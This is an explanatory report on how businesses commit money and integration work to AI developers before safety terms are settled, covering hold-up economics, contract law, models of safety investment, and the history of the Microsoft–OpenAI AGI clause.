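# Staged commitments between AI developers and the businesses that depend on them, made before safety terms are settled

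## What a staged commitment is and why safety terms come late

Companies that train large AI models sell access to them, and many other businesses build products on that access. The two sides rarely settle everything in one contract. In a staged commitment, they commit money, access, exclusivity or integration work in steps. For example, a bank might try a model for a month, then connect it to its customer records, then sign for a year's use. Safety terms are the conditions on how customers may use a model and on how its developer tests, releases, monitors or withdraws it. They can appear in a contract, in a policy that the developer publishes, or in law. The commitments often come before the safety terms, so a business may already have rebuilt part of its operations around a model when new restrictions arrive.

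### The parties

A developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A downstream partner is a business, cloud reseller or agency that builds products or operations on a developer's model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, count one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. One company can be both upstream and downstream of another. According to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, Amazon is upstream of Anthropic because it supplies cloud computing and hardware, and downstream because it offers Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map links among some 9,700 organisations, and they warn that public documents omit private deals. Privately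 negotiated safety terms are therefore hard to see from outside.

A customer-service chatbot, the example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), can involve four parties. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, an application company adds safety filters and its own product knowledge, and the end user types the questions. None of them necessarily sees or controls the whole chain. Government agencies may also buy through a reseller. Under the federal edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agency has an agreement with Anthropic but places its order with Carahsoft. End users typically don't negotiate with the developer, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers them too if the product they use includes Claude.

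### The steps

The first step is usually preview access, in which a developer lets chosen firms try a model early. The customer commits a few engineers' time to a preview. Developers also stage access for safety, releasing a model's capabilities to selected or verified users before others.

A pilot tests the model on one real task, and a firm can still leave without losing much. One large US utility planned to test whether Fable, an Anthropic model, could run its core power infrastructure. It cancelled because Anthropic refused to promise irrevocably that it would not retain the utility's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information. The utility lost little more than the time it had spent planning.

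The money goes into integration. To fit a large AI provider's agent, a specialist software firm may customise its interface to the agent's format, adapt its permissions to the provider's identity system, and assign a team to the partnership (Hydari and Muzaffar, *Going Headless?*, 2026). Some firms also fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the customer supplies data and expertise. The fine-tuned model then runs as an online service, so the customer generally cannot move it to a competitor.

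Promises about volume or exclusivity come next. A take-or-pay commitment obliges the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Exclusivity is a promise to supply, buy from or license to only one partner. Either side can attach a milestone condition, an event that must occur before it releases the next payment, right or level of access. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* says that software sellers traditionally use renewal season to talk customers into a larger annual commitment, and reports many stories of big customers renegotiating their contracts with model developers. Developers make binding promises too. US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff reported in January 2025 that the largest cloud providers had gained equity, revenue shares and certain control and exclusivity rights through their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

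No signed agreement marks the last step, dependence. A business is dependent once leaving would cost it more than accepting almost any change in terms. Some firms deliberately stop before that point. The Information reports that Nvidia limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and that the drug maker Novo Nordisk uses Claude but bars proprietary data from it.

### Four kinds of safety terms

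Use restrictions are safety terms that forbid customers from using the model in certain ways. In the standard edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the clause with that name mostly protects Anthropic's business by barring customers from building competing products, reselling the service without approval or reverse engineering it. Prohibitions on harmful uses, such as weapons work and tracking people without consent, are in the Usage Policy. The contract incorporates that policy by reference, so a customer who breaks the policy breaks the contract. Under the policy, a qualified person must also review certain legal, medical and financial recommendations before they reach the individual concerned. Anthropic reserves the right to update the policy "as our technology and the associated risks evolve", and it may write tailored restrictions into contracts with government customers.

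Release conditions set what must happen before a model or one of its capabilities becomes available, and to whom. Developers write many of these into their own programme rules. Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block outputs in certain high-risk domains, and customers with legitimate work there can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. A company building a security product can therefore have a valid contract and still be waiting for approval. Verification is how one side or a third party checks that the other side has met a condition. Here Anthropic does the checking, and its standard contract requires customers to answer reasonable questions about their identity and use.

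Terms on monitoring and data retention set what the developer may record, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. They can appear in a data-processing agreement, in a special arrangement with one customer, or on a help page, as Anthropic's 2026 retention rule did.

Withdrawal rights determine who may cut off access, on what grounds and how fast. Anthropic may end its standard contract without cause on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from providing the service. It may suspend service over a security risk, a suspected policy breach or a material increase in the cost of serving the customer. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension. Customers can be protected in turn by an exit right, a contractual right to leave with notice, data and time to move to another supplier.

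Law takes precedence over all four kinds, and neither party can change it. For a customer on standard terms, contract and policy differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic may change the contract on 30 days' notice. A customer that wants terms to stay fixed needs enough bargaining power to negotiate its own.

### Why the terms come late

A developer often does not know what it will be selling when it signs a contract, because one that lasts a year or more can cover models that do not exist yet. Tests for dangerous capabilities need a finished or nearly finished model, so their results tend to arrive shortly before release, after the large customers have signed.

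Developers then rewrite their policies to fit. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, published in August 2025, cited a year of rapid advances in agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It added a section on malicious computer and network activity, effective September 15, 2025. The previous policy had taken effect in June 2024, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates a further restructuring to November 12, 2026. A customer that signed in July 2024 would have worked under three versions by the end of 2026.

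A monitoring rule from June 2026 shows the whole sequence. Some of Anthropic's business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the company did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. That month it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that from June 9 the company would require prompts and outputs from both models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic gave the models' capability as the reason. Some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Older models stayed under the old terms, so the rule left existing arrangements formally intact, but a firm that had planned on always using the newest model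 with nothing stored could no longer do so.

Customers resisted the rule, which Anthropic had predicted would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, a Reuters story citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, pressed for irrevocable guarantees before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August. In November Anthropic relaxed its rule on where the data is stored. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported that customers would still have to keep the data for 30 days but could hold it in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption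 keys. Anthropic's software would scan it there and alert both sides to a suspected attack, without giving Anthropic access to the text. The company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers. The June version therefore probably burdened customers more than its purpose required, though this could be shown only after someone had built the scanning software.

Legislation also causes delay. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin on different dates over the following years, so a firm's obligations can change after it signs a contract. Anthropic's standard contract allows for this by letting changes that respond to law take effect as soon as Anthropic posts them, instead of after the usual 30 days.

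In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, a theoretical model of firms that build on an AI platform, Xie (2026) argues that an AI developer should not promise at the start to change nothing. Costs can shift, and a tool that looked harmless can turn out to be unsafe. A promise that froze every fee and access decision would also stop the platform from removing a failing product. Some safety terms have to be set late to work well, but this creates a difficulty for businesses that have already paid.

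### Hold-up in numbers

Integration work is a relationship-specific investment, which means it is worth much more with one partner than with any other. Hold-up is one side's power to demand better terms after the other has made such an investment. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) opens with the textbook case, in which a supplier pays to adapt its equipment for one customer, nobody else has any use for the adaptation, and the two negotiate the price afterwards.

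Suppose a firm must spend $10 million to build a developer's model into its product. The finished product is worth $25 million with this developer. With another developer, the same work would bring in only $4 million after paying for access. The agreed price is $8 million, so the firm expects to gain $7 million (25 − 10 − 8) and goes ahead.

Before spending anything, the firm would have refused any price above 15. Once it has spent the 10, it can't get that money back, so it only compares 25 less the price with the 4 available elsewhere, and it will stay at any price up to 21. At 21 it loses 6 overall, the same as if it left. The developer can now charge up to 6 more for the same model than the firm would have agreed to at the start.

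The developer could instead keep the price at 8 and add a safety condition. Its tests have shown that the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, so it requires a qualified person to review every recommendation. The firm has to hire reviewers, which reduces the product's value by 12, to 13. The firm loses 5 (13 − 10 − 8) but stays, because it would lose 6 by leaving. The condition was well-founded and nobody acted in bad faith, yet the firm does almost as badly as under the worst price rise.

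The firm may be unable to tell a genuine condition from a pretext, because the developer holds the test results and a rule invented to favour its own rival product would cost the firm the same 12. The developer can also shift the balance without reopening the contract. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a platform can change its eligibility rules or its agent's default choice of tools while leaving the headline terms untouched.

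Staging the work limits the firm's loss. Suppose the firm first spends 2 on a prototype, and spends the other 8 only after the parties have settled the safety terms. If those terms include the review requirement, continuing would cost 8 for the remaining work and 8 for access, but the result would be worth only 13. The firm stops and loses 2. The highest price it would accept at that stage is 17, compared with 15 before the prototype and 21 after the full integration, so the developer's leverage has grown by only 2.

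This depends on the terms staying fixed. If the developer can edit them on 30 days' notice, a firm that spends the 8 can be back in its earlier position a month later. Xie prefers to protect the firm with an exit right, under which the developer can still change its rules but the firm can take part of its investment elsewhere.

### What makes a commitment hard to reverse

The work a business has already put into one platform makes it hard to switch. Xie counts data connectors, permission settings, test suites, routines for handling exceptions and the record of completed tasks as part of that work. Some of the code can move, but much of the return on the work depends on things the platform holds, such as credentials and reputation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another. BCLP writes that developers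 and their cloud suppliers can revisit contractual rights over time, but that negotiation alone cannot undo deep technical dependence.

The developer's invoices don't include the cost of retraining staff. Employees learn where one model tends to go wrong and how to check it, and only part of that knowledge carries over to the next model. Certification can make switching even harder, since an auditor or regulator may have approved a system with a particular model inside, and replacing the model can reopen the approval. Hydari and Muzaffar advise firms to invest most in evidence trails, review processes and customer trust, because those keep their value with any supplier. In the example, following that advice would raise the 4.

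Public promises lower a firm's payoff from leaving. If leaving would otherwise yield 4, but the firm has announced the product to customers and investors and a public retreat would cost it 7, leaving yields minus 3. The firm will then pay up to 28 for access to a product worth 25.

Minimum payments make leaving more expensive. At the agreed price of 8, the firm in the example will accept a safety condition that removes up to 13 of the product's value. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the 8 even if it leaves, so it will accept a condition that removes up to 21.

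## What economics and contract law say about investing before terms are fixed

Economists have written about hold-up since the 1970s, mostly with factories and their suppliers in mind. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) and Williamson (1979) explained why a firm that fears hold-up may buy its trading partner instead of relying on a contract. Bresnahan and Levin write in a review that organisational economists generally treat such mergers as an efficient response to the difficulty of contracting. But a regional bank whose chatbot runs on OpenAI's models can't buy OpenAI, and most downstream partners likewise have to rely on contracts.

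### What a contract can protect

In the earlier example, a firm spends $10 million on integration for a product worth $25 million with this developer and $4 million with any other. If the contract fixes the access price at $8 million before the firm spends anything, the developer can no longer raise it to $21 million. But a fixed price does not protect the firm from a new safety condition, such as the review rule that cost it $12 million.

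An option is a right, but not a duty, to buy at a set price. A firm with an option on next year's model can read the test results and the safety terms before it pays for access, which a take-or-pay contract doesn't allow. But the firm still can't recover the money it spent on integration, so under the review rule it would buy and lose 5 as before.

Damages for breach of contract could cover the whole loss. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) compare the two standard remedies. Under expectation damages, the side that breaks the contract pays the other the profit it would have made. Under specific performance, a court orders the parties to carry out the contract. If the developer cuts the firm off in breach, the firm takes in 4 instead of the 17 it would have had after the access fee. Under expectation damages, the developer owes it the difference of 13, which leaves the firm with the gain of 7 that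 it expected at the start. Both remedies require a breach, so a developer that suspends service under a clause like Anthropic's owes nothing. Courts often refuse specific performance, and it would suit safety disputes badly because a judge would have to order a developer to keep running a model that the developer believes is dangerous.

Milestones help only if each one settles something, as the prototype stage did for the firm that waited for the safety terms. If the firm instead pays for the work in five instalments of 2 while the terms stay open, then after three instalments it has 4 left to spend and will accept any price up to 21 to finish. That is already the most the developer could charge after the firm had spent the full 10. Paying in stages therefore protects the firm very little if the safety terms are left to the last payment.

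Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990) started from the fact that no contract covers every event. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, whoever controls the asset decides what to do, and firms invest less when they expect someone else to capture the returns. With a language model, the asset is the model and the service that runs it, and the developer usually controls both. Under joint ownership, if either owner can veto a use of the model, either can threaten to, and the hold-up reappears between the owners. A customer could also buy shares in the developer without gaining any control. A one-fifth stake would return at most 2.6 of a price rise of 13. It would return none of the 12 that the review rule cost, because that money went to the reviewers, not the developer.

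### Investments that benefit the other side

It also matters who gains from the investment. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, separated "selfish" investments, which benefit the investor, from "cooperative" ones, which benefit the investor's partner. A seller invests selfishly by cutting its own production costs and cooperatively by improving the product for one buyer. Earlier work had shown that contracts could secure efficient selfish investment. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, reports that contracts have no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit themselves not to renegotiate. Vercammen also shows that contracts are generally valuable under a different assumption about what information the buyer and seller have.

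Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one customer, raising its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine. The customer holds an option to buy at $15,000, which it will use only if the supplier has adapted the machine, so the supplier adapts it and earns $7,000. But if the customer can drop the option and make its own offer, it will offer $1,000 once the supplier has spent the $8,000, and the supplier will accept because the alternative is nothing. A supplier who expects this won't adapt the machine.

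Most integration work is selfish in this technical sense, because it raises the product's value to the firm that paid for it. A firm that gets its terms in writing before it spends the money can therefore expect some protection. Safety work, by contrast, is often cooperative. When a developer tests and adjusts a model for a hospital's cases, the hospital gets a safer product, but the developer pays for the work and has to recover the cost through a price that the hospital may try to renegotiate.

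### A hold-up experiment with AI agents

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (October 2026) reports an experiment that used exactly these numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played seller and buyer, each instructed to maximise its own side's profit. They met once per game, and three pairings of the models across 96 business scenarios gave 288 games for each kind of contract. The paper compares its results with a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in which people played the same game for euros. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted the product.

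| Contract | After the seller has decided whether to adapt | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a commonly quoted price | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead automatically at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
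| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

Under the fixed price, a seller gets $15,000 whether or not it adapts, so it saves the $8,000 by not adapting. The buyer agents anticipated this and refused to sign in every game. People and agents differed most under the renegotiable option. Hoppe and Schmitz thought that people had treated the contract price as a benchmark for what each side was entitled to, even though the buyer was free to ignore it. The agents did ignore it. No seller had adapted under this option, so the researchers asked buyer agents separately what they would offer for an adapted unit, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 or more.

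To test whether the agents had just remembered the textbook answer, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use its option even on an unadapted unit, which made adapting a waste. All 48 sellers who faced this choice declined to adapt. Removing the instruction to maximise profit also changed no investment decisions.

This is only indirect evidence about companies. The agents knew every payoff and had no reputation or later deal to protect, whereas a developer and a customer negotiating over access to a model can only guess at each other's payoffs and usually expect to deal again. Their negotiators may also feel, as many of the human subjects apparently did, that an agreed price deserves some respect. The human players weren't companies either, and the two experiments differed in their subjects, incentives and interfaces. In this game the seller invests and the buyer benefits,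 but in most AI integrations the buyer invests for its own benefit. The result applies more directly to firms that let AI agents do their purchasing. The researchers recommend that these firms use an option that rules out renegotiation, which is hard to arrange because two parties who have signed a contract can normally agree to replace it.

### Agreements that leave terms open

Businesses often spend money before they have a contract. American law students learn about this from *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965). Hoffman, a baker, wanted to run a Red Owl grocery franchise and told the company's local manager that he had about $18,000, which the manager said would be no problem. Hoffman sold a small grocery store that he had bought to gain experience, and paid $1,000 towards a building lot in another town. Red Owl then asked for $24,000, later $26,000 and finally $34,000, and the deal collapsed.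 The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Hoffman could recover his costs, although the parties had never agreed on essential terms.

Scott, in *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores and the Myth of Precontractual Reliance*, examined the full trial transcript and found that the dispute arose because the parties had never discussed whether the $18,000 Hoffman was to invest could include borrowed money. Hoffman meant to get $7,500 of it from his father-in-law, while Red Owl wanted him to put in his own capital. A business that builds on a model while its developer is still working out the safety terms is in a similar position, and it should not count on a verdict like Hoffman's. Scott calls the case an outlier that courts have not followed even in Wisconsin, and his survey shows that courts overwhelmingly refuse to impose liability for what people say in early negotiations.

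A preliminary agreement, such as a letter of intent, a term sheet or a memorandum of understanding, records the terms the parties have settled and leaves the others for later. Signing one often creates a duty to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith, but according to *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, lawyers still find that duty confusing and unpredictable after decades of judgments. Hwang (2019) proposes reading these documents as signs of a deal's momentum instead of as contracts. On that view, a customer that starts integration because it has a letter of intent is relying on the deal's momentum.

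Schwartz and Scott (2007), in *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements*, explain why businesses sign such documents. The parties don't yet know which of several forms the project should take, so they settle what they can. One side may then deliberately hold back its own investment after the other has started spending. Schwartz and Scott argue that courts should award the side that invested its verifiable reliance, meaning the money it can prove it spent. The firm in the example could recover some or all of its 10, but none of the 7 it hoped to gain. In a large sample of appeal cases, they found that courts sometimes protect this spending when they should, and sometimes err because they misunderstand what the parties were doing.

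This remedy is for strategic delay. A developer that runs its safety tests on schedule, finds a problem and adds a condition has not delayed anything, so the customer would probably have to bear the cost. Making developers pay in every such case could encourage customers to spend too much before the contract. *Precontractual Reliance* (Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar, 2001) shows that businesses do this if the other side must always repay all the wasted money, and that they spend too little if nobody is ever liable for it.

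Developing a product together can also protect partners from opportunism. In *Contracting for Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) observed that companies in fast-moving industries were not merging as predicted. Producers that could not stay at the front of every technology were instead working with independent partners, "braiding" formal contracts with informal understandings and developing products in rounds. Each partner invests in learning what the other can do, and would have to repeat that investment with anyone else. Gilson and colleagues argue that these switching costs deter opportunism even where formal contracts and the prospect of future business cannot.

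The argument works only if both sides have something to lose. That may be true of a developer and a cloud company that design chips together. A developer with thousands of customers on standard terms loses little when one of them leaves, while that customer loses its integration work. If only one side would lose much by leaving, the switching costs create the hold-up problem they were supposed to solve.

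### Building for one platform

Companies that sell specialised AI software for accounting, law or healthcare face this imbalance when they offer their product through a general-purpose agent. Some founders and investors want them to "go headless", giving up their own interface and letting the agent call their software in the background. Hydari and Muzaffar apply Williamson's theory to companies that customise for a single platform. Even if a revenue-sharing deal keeps the same percentage, the platform can send less traffic, change its refund rules or bundle a competing product of its own.

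A company with a negotiated contract can ask for notice before the platform retires an interface, limits on how the platform uses customer data, audit rights, and help with the transition if the deal ends. Most companies that depend on AI platforms have no negotiated contract and connect through open protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, a public standard for linking agents to outside tools. An open protocol makes it easier to connect to another agent, but it doesn't stop the platform from building a substitute for the company's product. OpenAI featured a plugin from the software company Wolfram in 2023 and later discontinued plugins.

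Hydari and Muzaffar recommend supporting several platforms and keeping direct relationships with customers. The earlier example shows roughly when this is worth the money. Suppose the firm spends 2 more, 12 in all, to make its product also work with a second developer, where the product would be worth 12 after access fees. If all goes well, the firm gains 5 instead of 7. If the first developer charges as much as it can, the firm breaks even instead of losing 6. Supporting the second developer is the better choice if the firm thinks the chance of the first developer charging that much is above one in four. The recommendation rests on theory and illustrative cases. They did not measure whether companies that spread their work across platforms fared better, and they accept that some products, such as simple document extraction, do well as components inside someone else's agent.

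### Who pays for making a model safer

Developers and their customers also have commercial reasons to make a model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much they would spend on safety. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

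The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect, then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. Everyone chooses with the later steps in mind.

A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(effective safety data)^β

Here a is the cost of a sale with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents add to it, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. Effective safety data is the firm's own data plus the provider's data raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, because the provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's work. With a = $30, b = $2 and β = 1, a sale costs $32 at one unit of effective data, $30.50 at four units and $30.25 at eight, so each extra unit saves less than the one before.

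If six firms sell fairly similar products (0.75 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical) and the price of data leads each to choose eight units, the model's formulas put the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit at four. The firms overshoot because a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, and it counts its own gain but not their loss. When all six do this, much of the gain cancels out. Including customers' gains as buyers raises the best level to about 7.3, a figure that still leaves out the harm that accidents do to them.

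The provider has the opposite problem. Its data helps all six firms, but it pays for the data before it negotiates the fees. Assume that the provider and the firms pay the same price for data, that ρ is one half, that the firms pay a flat subscription, and that the provider's bargaining power lets it keep half of whatever the firms gain. The provider then does best with 2.25 units, one of which is the model's baseline safety and costs nothing extra. These count as 1.5 for each firm, so each firm adds 6.5 of its own. Going up to 9 units, which would count as 3, would cost the provider 6.75 more and save the six firms 9 in total. The industry would gain, but the provider would recover only 4.5 through higher fees, so it stops at 2.25. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The firms would together be willing to pay for the extra work, but separate fee negotiations don't produce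 that payment.

The developer's safety work is a cooperative investment in Hausch and Che's sense, and here the developer suffers the hold-up. In this example, its reluctance to invest doesn't make the products less safe, because each firm adds enough of its own work to reach eight units. But the industry pays for some of the same work six times. Safety can suffer when the developer does so much that the firms add nothing themselves, which can happen when there are many firms.

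The type of fee matters too, because if the firms pay per token (the unit of text by which developers usually charge), the fee raises the cost of every sale and weakens each firm against its rivals. With the same numbers, each dollar the provider collects costs the firm about $1.39, and the provider's best choice drops from 2.25 units to about 1.2.

In the main model, only the downstream firms bear the losses from accidents, through fines and damaged reputation. Tsoy also considers a regulator that moves part of the existing liability to the provider. The provider then raises its fees to match, and neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes. This result depends on the parties setting the fee after they know who is liable. If a customer agreed to a three-year price before the rule existed, the provider bears the added liability until renewal. Adding rival providers lowers fees but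 leaves safety spending the same, as long as switching providers is costly for the firms. Without switching costs, competition would remove all of the providers' profit.

The model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. It assumes that the firms are alike, that no firm can use AI to drive its competitors out, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. It is purely theoretical and uses no data from real contracts.

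### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces the total, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, but a very strict one can make firms stop using the provider's AI or push the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, had found that a weak minimum can do harm. In the simplest version of their game, a general-purpose developer raises an AI model's safety to some level, and one specialist firm then raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two agree how to split the revenue before either starts work.

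With an even split and no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already meets. The developer can now do nothing, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by raising safety from 0 to 0.49 alone, at a cost of 0.2401 against revenue of 0.245. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, and the final product is slightly less safe than before. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen rule could cut safety by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in every version of this simple game in which the two sides share the revenue.

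A stronger rule on both sides has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as without regulation. An informal agreement could not have achieved this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, where it earns 0.3125 and the developer only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues conclude that companies may ask for regulation because it makes each side's promise credible. A private contract could do the same if a court could measure how safe the product was.

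Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to the earlier model's simplified costs and to the fact that it doesn't model competition and bargaining directly. In Laufer's formulas, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so when the developer cuts back, safety falls until it reaches the legal minimum. In Tsoy's, each firm aims for a fixed total and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. The timing of the price also matters. A provider that bargains after doing its safety work gets a lower fee if it has left more of the work to its customers, whereas Laufer's developer has already secured its share.

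Which economic model fits better depends on the contract. A pay-as-you-go customer can see how safe an AI model is before agreeing on a price, but a long partnership often fixes the revenue share before the developer has built the model. If a rule then requires only the partner to meet a minimum level of safety, the developer has the same reason as in Laufer's game to leave the safety work to the partner.

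## Microsoft and OpenAI: exclusivity, licences and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. It has since committed a total of $13 billion, supplied computing for OpenAI's models and built them into its own products. In return it received rights to OpenAI's technology, which would shrink if OpenAI ever created artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most human work. This "AGI clause" was a safety term as well as a commercial one, because it would have kept the most powerful systems from an investor. The clause lasted until April 2026, and the companies never published their contract's definition of AGI.

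### The 2019 licence

OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of Microsoft's $1 billion investment was therefore likely to return to it as payment for computing. OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing and that building a product would have changed its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

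OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and a system might outperform people in a test long before any employer trusted it with the work. Neither company announced in 2019 who would decide these questions.

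Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune that the deal did not conflict with the organisation's anti-corporate origins, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. This discretion was probably a better safeguard than the boundary at AGI, because OpenAI could hold back a dangerous model without proving anything about it, whereas the boundary had no effect until someone decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. By October 2025, however, Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products in general, so little of the option Brockman described can have remained.

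### A definition in dollars

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in terms of profit. According to a TechCrunch summary of the story, quoted by Willison, an undisclosed 2023 agreement meant that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. In documents it gave to investors, OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion.

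The maximum existed because OpenAI's commercial arm capped investors' profits and owed anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The definition made sense for an investor because Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI was able to pay it in full.

The definition was unsuitable as a safety term because it was based on profit rather than dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would still count as "pre-AGI" if it earned little, while a sufficiently profitable advertising business might meet the threshold. Applying the definition would also have required judgement, since the test was the ability to generate the profits and the parties would have had to agree on a forecast.

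It is also unclear whether OpenAI's board had to wait for the $100 billion profit threshold before declaring AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes two separate triggers that could end Microsoft's access to new models, a declaration of AGI, which only the board could make, and a profitability threshold. In either case Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to all later ones. If the board could act alone, it could have threatened a declaration at any time to get better terms. If the profit test always applied, that threat would not have been credible while OpenAI was far from $100 billion.

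The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. This weakened Microsoft's bargaining position, since Microsoft couldn't easily use what it had learned from OpenAI to build a replacement. Businesses that bought OpenAI's models through Azure had no part in the decision to declare AGI, but a declaration would have cut them off from later versions on that service.

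### October 2025: the expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to drop its profit cap and turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company legally allowed to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's support mattered for this. The two companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in September (Microsoft, 2025). The definitive agreement followed on October 28, after what Ámbito describes as almost a year of difficult negotiations.

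Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. The summary contains no procedure for Microsoft to call on the panel. If OpenAI built a system that met the definition and did not declare it, the panel would apparently have nothing to verify.

OpenAI would have had good reason to declare AGI. Once the panel agreed, Microsoft's licence and its right to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

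OpenAI would also have lost something if AGI had been declared. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits, but described them as far larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A declaration would have freed Microsoft from those limits. Microsoft was also paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and the end of revenue sharing might have stopped those payments too.

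The panel made the test more independent, but outsiders could not judge by how much. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. In a joint podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, made clear that they did not share a definition. The old definition relied on the most that early investors could receive, which was no longer a fixed sum once the profit cap was removed. The companies therefore had to either keep the $100 billion figure without that basis or write a new test.

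In the rest of the agreement, the companies traded commercial rights. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now develop products with third parties, although any resulting API products had to run on Azure. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria" that the companies also left unpublished.

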